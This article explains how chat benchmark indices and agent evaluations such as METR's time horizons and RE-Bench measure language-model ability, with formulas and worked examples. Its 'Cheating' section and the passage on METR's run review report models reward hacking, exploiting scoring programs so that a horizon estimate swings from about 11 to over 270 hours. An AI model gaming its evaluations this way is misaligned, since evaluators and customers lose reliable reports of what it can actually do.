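# AI Autonomy and Research-Engineering Performance Compared with Chat Benchmark Indices

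## What chat benchmark indices and agent evaluations measure

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Developers and researchers measure their ability in two broad ways. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each of which the model answers in one reply. An agent evaluation gives the model a task, a computer and some tools, lets it work through many steps, and scores what it has produced at the end. Results from many benchmarks, or from users' votes between chat replies, are often published as a single number for general ability, called a chat benchmark index. Agent evaluations are more useful for judging how much work a model can do alone. Some of them test research engineering, the programming side of machine-learning research, which includes training models, speeding up code and running experiments.

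A model that can answer doctoral-level physics questions may not be able to handle a day's programming by itself. How well performance on one kind of test predicts performance on the other depends on how much the two have in common.

### One reply against eight hours of work

GPQA is a typical static benchmark. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that domain experts wrote so that a search engine would be of little help. Experts who have or are working towards a PhD in the field get 65% right. Skilled people from other fields get 34% after an average of more than half an hour with the open web, and blind guessing yields 25%. Many published scores use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions that two expert checkers both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

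A sample question on Inspect Evals' *GPQA* page describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. The model needs the uncertainty principle, which implies that a state with a shorter lifetime has a less precise energy. For the shorter-lived state, the uncertainty is a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴, is larger than that. The model replies with a letter, and a program compares it with the key. The question is hard for most people, but the model takes no actions in the world before answering, and muddled reasoning doesn't lower its score if the letter is right.

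*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that takes a human expert about eight hours. The agent gets a Python program that replays trades on past data. It must make the program up to thirty times faster by writing CUDA kernels (small routines that run on Nvidia's graphics chips) without changing what the program does. Without being told where to start, the agent has to read the code, measure which parts are slow, pick one worth moving to the chip, write the kernel and check that the results still match. A kernel may compile but give wrong results on rare inputs, or it may give correct results without speeding up the program, because copying data to the chip takes as long as the kernel saves. Each time the agent finds such a problem, it must decide whether to fix the kernel, try another part of the program or start over, and it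 must still be pursuing the original aim hours into the work.

So the long task, unlike the question, requires choosing actions, noticing errors, recovering from them and staying on course. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs into categories that fit this well: poor planning or choice of tool, faulty reasoning, giving up too early, and repeating an action that had already failed. Of these, only faulty reasoning is an obvious way to get a GPQA question wrong.

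The length of a task also affects whether an agent finishes it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that mistakes can propagate and compound over many steps. For example, an agent that gets each of fifty steps right 98% of the time and never corrects an error would finish about 36% of its tasks (0.98⁵⁰). An agent that corrects most of its errors can make them fairly often and still finish.

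Agent evaluations are also scored differently. A grader usually checks the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking passes only if the reservation exists in the database. Random guessing would rarely score 25%, as it does on four-option multiple-choice questions. Evaluators may report the share of tasks the agent passed, a score relative to a human expert's solution, or a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model has a 50% chance of success.

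### How evaluators build an index

The simplest index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, computes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index from nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Someone has to choose the weights. For instance, a set of 3,000 factual questions counts for 15% of the total, and 66 tasks in a command-line terminal count for 10%. Terminal tasks are agent work, so the index now combines chat and agent scores. A plain average also requires a score for every model on every test, and it treats ten points gained on an easy test the same as ten points gained on a hard test of the same weight.

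Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses no answer key at all. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the procedure. A visitor to the website types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply before learning which model wrote it. A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into ratings. It gives each model a strength ξ and sets the probability that model A beats model B at

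P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

The computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Earlier versions of the site reported Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and analysts still often convert the strengths to the Elo scale. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead on this scale means odds of about 10 to 1. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning a vote.

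The familiar Arena rating covers chat, though Arena's *FAQ* lists a separate leaderboard for agents. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns and replies averaged 269 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A vote on such a conversation records which of two short replies someone preferred, so it is probably weak evidence of whether a model can keep a project on track for a day.

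A third method derives the weights from the data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tabulates 77 models' scores on standard benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Each model can be treated as a point with one coordinate per benchmark. The first principal component is the line through these points along which the models spread out most, and a model's index value is its position along that line. This position is a weighted sum of the model's scores. A benchmark gets a large weight if models differ widely on it and its scores rise and fall with the others. Ruan and colleagues interpret the result as "general capability". But the line depends on which benchmarks are in the table, and none of these requires a model to take actions,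 so the component is general only across tasks answered in a single reply.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It addresses the problem that no two models have taken quite the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the underlying formula. For model m on benchmark b, the expected score is

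score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty, because a small gain in capability can then take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

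Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 therefore has an expected score of σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 would get about 39% and 25%. The ten-point difference in ECI changes the expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope.

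In practice, researchers estimate capabilities from scores. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A fitting program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, which links the benchmarks and allows a model from 2023 to be compared with one from 2025. The units are arbitrary, and adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

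Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI but only 49% on WeirdML. By the formula, its ARC-AGI score implies a capability of about 150 and its WeirdML score one of about 145. The fitted capability falls between the two, so the model scores higher than predicted on ARC-AGI and lower than predicted on WeirdML. These differences between actual and predicted scores are called residuals. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* page recomputes the index from software or mathematics tests alone, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. If a model is unusually good or bad at long autonomous work, a general index will tend to obscure this by averaging across benchmarks, and the difference will appear in the residuals.

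### Scaffold, elicitation and saturation

A language model on its own answers one prompt and stops. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and calls the part that runs the loop a "harness", while Anthropic treats the words as synonyms. Under either usage, an agent score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the same model can score differently with a different scaffold.

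Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into prompts, scaffold and computing budget to bring out a model's best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that without it, evaluators may significantly underestimate what a model can do. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for autonomous abilities, published guidelines for separating spurious failures from real ones. A failure is spurious if a small fix would solve it, such as when the scaffold accidentally cuts off half the instructions or the agent submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left. METR advises evaluators to apply the fix or count the run as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as losing sight of the goal or not using information from earlier in the task, count as real limits. METR calls these categories informed guesses, and the border between them is surely blurry. Multiple-choice questions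 leave much less room for spurious failures, so careless elicitation will usually lower agent scores more than question-answering scores. Part of any measured gap between the two may therefore come from the evaluator's scaffold.

Saturation distorts chat benchmark scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to its ceiling. GPQA Diamond is nearly saturated. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 95.3%, a difference of two questions out of 198. The logistic formula shows why this happens. With ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, models at 170 and 180 on the ECI scale would have expected scores of 99.4% and 99.9%, whereas the same ten-point gap lower on the scale separated 25% from 72%. Epoch AI estimates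 that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is a large part of the reason for combining many of them into one index.

### What it could mean for autonomy to lag

The claim that autonomous work lags behind question answering can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The claimed lag may be a difference in level, meaning that on a given date the best models match or beat human experts at answering questions but fall short of them on long tasks. To check this, an evaluator needs human results on both the questions and the long tasks, with a stated time limit, since an expert with eight hours produces better code than the same expert with two. The lag in this sense closes when current models perform as well relative to experts on the long tasks as they do on the questions.

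The claim may instead be about dates, meaning that models reached some human standard on questions in one year and the same standard on long tasks only later. The lag is then the time between two dates, for example the month in which a model first passed the experts' 69.7% on GPQA Diamond (the baseline that Inspect Evals gives) and the month in which one first equalled experts at eight-hour programming tasks. Those two dates give the size of the delay but not its trend. Showing that the delay is shrinking requires a series of standards, each harder than the last, with a shorter delay at each. Somebody must also decide which question set corresponds to which length of task, because no natural correspondence exists.

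The gap between question-answering and agent scores can change even when the time delay between them does not, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose that both kinds of score follow the same S-shaped curve, with agents always eighteen months behind. When question answering is at 50%, agents are at 5%. Nine months later the scores are 82% and 18%, and fifteen months after that they are 98% and 73%. The gap grows from 45 points to 64, then shrinks to 25. It shrinks because question answering has almost reached the maximum score, not because the delay has shortened.

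The remaining meaning concerns ranking, as when an index ranks model A above model B and an agent evaluation ranks B above A. This can happen even if agent performance is neither delayed nor lower. Conversely, if every model scored forty points worse on agent tasks than on questions but the order stayed the same, there would be a large level gap and no disagreement in ranking. The usual measure is rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The lag closes in this sense if the correlation rises towards 1 from one generation of models to the next, or if the residuals of agent scores shrink. A list of models from 2022 to 2026 will show strong agreement on almost any pair of tests because the oldest models do badly at everything, so it is more informative to compare models of about the same date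 and index score.

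## How METR measures the length of task a model can finish

METR measures autonomous work by how long the same work takes people. It pays experts to complete a large set of computer tasks while being timed, gives AI agents the same tasks, and calculates each model's 50% time horizon from the results. METR's graph of these horizons against release dates is now one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who says the benchmark introduces many people to the argument that AI will matter a great deal.

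A two-hour horizon refers to the time experts need for a task, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than experts on the tasks they finish, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

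### The tasks

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper with the CUDA task, uses 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from a minute to about thirty hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems that should each take an expert about eight hours. The researchers wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions", which are single steps that take a programmer between one and thirty seconds.

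Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data to another format, with the rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. The CUDA job takes eight hours.

A program scores every task, so METR can use only work that a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions because models failed them, but METR did not choose its tasks this way. Choosing questions for that reason makes models look worse relative to people than they are.

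Many of the atomic actions are multiple-choice questions, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that tasks under a minute test knowledge and require no agency. They are effectively static-benchmark questions. The researchers needed them to measure models from before 2023, so the early years of METR's trend mostly record question answering and only the later years record autonomous work. When they repeated the analysis without the atomic actions, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. The change in task type doesn't seem to produce the trend, but because of it the graph can't show how far agents lagged behind question answering in 2020.

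Tasks come in families of similar problems, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. An agent that can do one can probably do the other, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three standalone tasks.

In January 2026 METR replaced this suite (Time Horizon 1, or TH1) with Time Horizon 1.1. The old tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and models were catching up with them. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), an analysis of METR's public data, found 155 tasks in both suites and therefore warns against treating the releases as independent replications. Any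 trend that appears in both is partly due to the shared tasks.

### Timing the experts

METR's contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The first study used over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR paid people extra for speed or success, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

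METR sets the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half, so one very slow person has less effect on the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the usual number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

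The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. On some real issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less than a day's work by someone who knows the code.

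### From runs to a horizon

METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and makes any changes needed to prevent spurious failures. It then launches six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, with a limit on tokens and time. (METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives eight as the typical number.) Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may contain reward hacking, where the agent gets its score by exploiting the scoring program. Several people review the flagged runs and decide how to re-score them. The process takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

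METR now has a list of passes and failures, with a human time for each task. It fits a logistic curve to this list, separately for each model. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for stronger models, and β says how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the horizon h the odds are even, so the left side is 0 and log₂(h) = α / β. Putting h back into the formula gives a more readable version:

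p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h))).

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope β of 0.6 would have about a 23% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2). At the 80% horizon, the log-odds of success are log(4), or 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than two hours, which is about 24 minutes. This makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

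This is nearly the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes humans. The result is a length of time, which anyone can understand, but its validity depends on whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for a machine.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post on the first study, reports that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, but this is a prediction about averages. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On a particular two-hour task, a model with a two-hour horizon is therefore less like a coin toss than the definition suggests, because running it again will often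 give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in the whole data set were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given a task's length. METR therefore learns much less from six runs on one task than from runs on six different tasks.

The 80% horizons call for more caution than the 50% ones. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't move separately. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a model that improves only on tasks it usually fails can get a lower 80% horizon, because the better results on long tasks flatten the whole curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

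The researchers calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw new samples of task families, tasks and runs from their data, allowing repeats, and refit the curve each time. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite, but it doesn't account for errors in the human times, which the calculation treats as exact.

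### Horizons from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

The horizon has grown from seconds to days in seven years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with its interval. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the news site The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR has changed its task suite and corrected its calculations, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

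| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | about 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Metavert |
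| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | Faisal |

Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This roughly matches the table, where the horizon grows from two seconds to fifty minutes over six years, a factor of 1,500 or ten and a half doublings. Kwa and colleagues also suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. When TH1.1 came out, the commentary *METR Time Horizons* put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. According to Faisal, METR's November 2026 update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

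METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the fit doesn't force horizons to grow exponentially. The straight line on a logarithmic scale appears only when METR plots the results. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one (a curve that speeds up until it becomes infinite at some date), but the exponential fitted much better for models up to March 2025. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down, and without a slowdown the height of the plateau would be a guess.

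It is unclear whether the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* attributed it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. That had not happened by November 2026. In January 2026, Cotra's own median forecast was that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, the length of a work week. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to the median.

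The change in pace greatly affects extrapolations. Kwa and colleagues calculated in 2025 that the trend would reach a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A trend that starts from 40 hours in late 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length around the middle of 2027.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper assesses public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Its new suite, Time Horizon 2 (TH2), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. For work with a checkable answer, the length of task models can finish is still growing exponentially.

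The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR now has its own capability index, the MCI, in addition to time horizons. Indices such as Epoch AI's can place models on a scale without timing a human, which helps when a single human attempt would take a week or more.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgment and offer no quick feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal adds that OpenAI admits to a similar gap in its own data.

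The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and most coding. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of fast timelines, welcomed the more creative tests and told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall did not surprise him.

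Two kinds of task are weak evidence, and "useful to METR" is a demanding standard that many human designs would presumably also fail. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that autonomy is what lags. Models fell short at scoring arguments, which doesn't obviously require a long chain of actions and could be done in one reply, as on a static benchmark. Designing an evaluation takes longer, but models may struggle mainly with judging what is worth measuring, and a longer time horizon on checkable software tasks wouldn't necessarily help with that.

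The first study contained a milder version of this finding. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which would suggest that the gap is not widening. All of these tasks were scored automatically, so even the messy ones were tidier than designing an evaluation.

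### Too few long tasks

The horizon is most uncertain for the best models. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. It also argued that a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, because the topics of those tasks were public. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other data sets, which is reasonable support for the trend but not for the horizon of any single model.

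The same problem now affects longer tasks. Cotra explains that there are far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones, and that METR more often has to guess their human times. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range. The interval is this wide because of saturation. If a model passes most of the long tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% lies near or beyond the longest tasks in the data, and one or two extra failures can move that point a long way.

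Small decisions in the calculation also affect the estimates. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it found a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme, and correcting it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* puts the reduction at up to 20% for recent models and less for older ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. TH2 has longer tasks, but it relies on estimates of how long people would take, so some of the uncertainty moves from the models' results to the human times.

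### Cheating

Reward hacking can change a horizon estimate even more than a shortage of tasks can. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. The higher figure is nearly seven working weeks and about nine times as long as the longest tasks in TH1.1.

The logistic formula helps explain a swing this large. With a slope of 0.6, it predicts that a model with an 11-hour horizon passes 42% of 16-hour tasks and a model with a 270-hour horizon passes 92%. Cheating on half of the 16-hour tasks would be enough to turn one result into the other.

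It isn't clear whether METR should count cheating as failure or success. If it counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly but found a shortcut first. If it counts cheating as success, the time horizon includes tasks the model never did. Counting it as failure seems better for estimating how much useful work a model will deliver, since a solution that only exploits the scoring program is useless to a customer. To find an upper limit on ability, METR would probably have to run the tasks again with the loopholes closed. Static benchmarks have a related weakness, since a model may have seen the answers in training, but a multiple-choice question gives it no scoring program to tamper with.

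### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on the TH1.1 data with 26 models. They first replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), shared by all models, that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls. In a second version, they gave each task its own difficulty, which depends on its human time, its family and a random remainder, and accounted for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

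The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. So a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph.

To test whether the flexible curve was better, the researchers divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of the flexible curve beat the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy, though for most individual models the advantage was too small to be certain. The advantage was concentrated among models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so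 the finding barely changes the horizons of 2026.

METR had partly anticipated the criticism. In January 2026 it wrote that a flexible curve, in which the success rate never rises as tasks get longer, would be better than its two-number formula. It had not used one because the 80% horizon was something of an afterthought and because it wanted methods that were easy to understand. In March it added that allowing a task's difficulty to differ from what its human completion time suggests seemed relatively unlikely to move horizons outside their published intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some of the GPT-4-era models fell outside those intervals.

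Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's general ability on the suite, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's graph therefore seems to be a very good record of models' ability on these tasks, but the conversion to human time is weaker. They do not challenge the exponential growth in the data, but they see no reason to assume that the near-straight line relating difficulty to task length will continue beyond about a day, where TH2 now has to measure. If difficulty barely rises between, say, two days and two weeks, horizons could shoot up without much change in what models can do, whereas a steep rise could make horizons stall while models keep improving.

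### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as an exact number, even if it comes from one or two people or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong on November 29, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all human times are too short by the same factor, correcting them raises every horizon by that factor and leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. The horizons themselves are less certain, and their confidence intervals widen by 14% on average once they include the uncertainty in human times. If METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from each other, all horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. At a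 doubling time of 3.6 months, that shift equals about four months of progress, which could noticeably change a comparison of dates between agents and question answering.

Failed attempts are a separate source of error, because METR averages only the times of successful ones. If two people finish a task in five hours and two others give up, it is surely harder than a five-hour task. Accounting for failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, so METR's published figures may be somewhat low.

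The trend may also be biased, because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the recorded times would be too short by a larger factor for long tasks than for easy ones, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

METR holds models to a fixed 50% success rate at every task length, while people's own success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's contractors. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and models would match people at all lengths in about 2026 or 2027. This comparison is fairer in principle, but it depends heavily on the weakest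 part of METR's data. The contractors had an eight-hour limit and could earn a bonus for speed, so some who failed a long task might have finished it with another day or a stronger incentive to persist.

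## Research-engineering tests scored against human experts

METR's time horizon compares models with people indirectly, through the length of the tasks. A more direct method is to give experts and agents the same open-ended engineering problem and compare their solutions. Each solution gets a score rather than a pass or fail, so the results show how far an agent is above or below an expert. For example, a program that runs in 40 seconds scores better than one that runs in 50.

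RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), from 2024, is the best-known test of this kind. It consists of seven machine-learning problems, which METR later included in its time-horizon suite. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on self-improving robotic agents, explains that agents must improve a given machine-learning system within a time budget, which takes repeated rounds of work, while ordinary coding tests take only one.

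### How RE-Bench scores a solution

Human experts had eight hours for each attempt at a problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four of the seven problems. One is to train the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions, and another is to build a scaffold for programming contests in the language Rust. The third, Scaling Law Experiment, concerns the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and computing budget. The fourth, Optimise LLM Foundry, is to make a training script faster.

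Raw results on these problems come in different units, so evaluators convert them to a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result).

An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that matches a human-written reference solution scores 1. Scores have no upper limit.

In Optimise LLM Foundry, for example, the agent receives a script that takes 300 seconds to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. To make the script faster, the agent has to find out what is slow, which might be loading the data, converting files or the training itself, then change something and time the script again. The human reference solution takes 94 seconds. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the time to 47 seconds.

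Google DeepMind calls this double the human baseline, which is right for speed, since 94 / 47 = 2. With times in seconds, the formula gives a score of only (300 − 47) / (300 − 94), or 1.23. If the times are first converted to logarithms, so that each halving counts equally, it gives log(300/47) / log(300/94), or 1.60. The size of a normalised score well above 1 therefore depends a good deal on the scale chosen for the raw result, although the choice of scale doesn't affect whether a score is above or below 1.

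### Why agents won at two hours and lost at longer budgets

In the first results, from 2024, agents scored higher than experts when both had two hours, but experts scored higher with more time. This is partly because an agent can read the code and try a standard trick within minutes, while a person may spend most of two hours getting to know the problem.

The rest depends on how evaluators use a longer budget. An agent that has run out of ideas gains little from another six hours, so restarting several times and keeping the best result can work better. Google DeepMind follows the original study in doing this, splitting a 32-hour budget into sixteen two-hour runs. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding an excellent solution in any one run, it has a 34% chance of finding one in four runs and an 81% chance in sixteen.

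But the returns diminish. Suppose that an agent's scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, so that high scores are possible but increasingly rare. The expected best score in k runs is then

0.2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

which is 0.20 for one run, 0.42 for four and 0.68 for sixteen. Now take an expert who scores 0.1 after two hours, 0.6 after eight and 1 after 32. (All these numbers are invented.) The agent wins at two hours and loses at eight and at 32. Each new run throws away whatever the previous one learned, whereas the expert keeps building on the same understanding of the problem.

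The crossing can also disappear suddenly. If the mean of a single run rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the expected best scores become 0.35, 0.73 and 1.18, and the agent beats the same expert at all three budgets. In this example, the agent has only become better at working for two hours, and its higher scores at longer budgets come from repeating two-hour runs and keeping the best result. A high RE-Bench score at a long budget is thus weaker evidence of sustained autonomy than the number of hours suggests.

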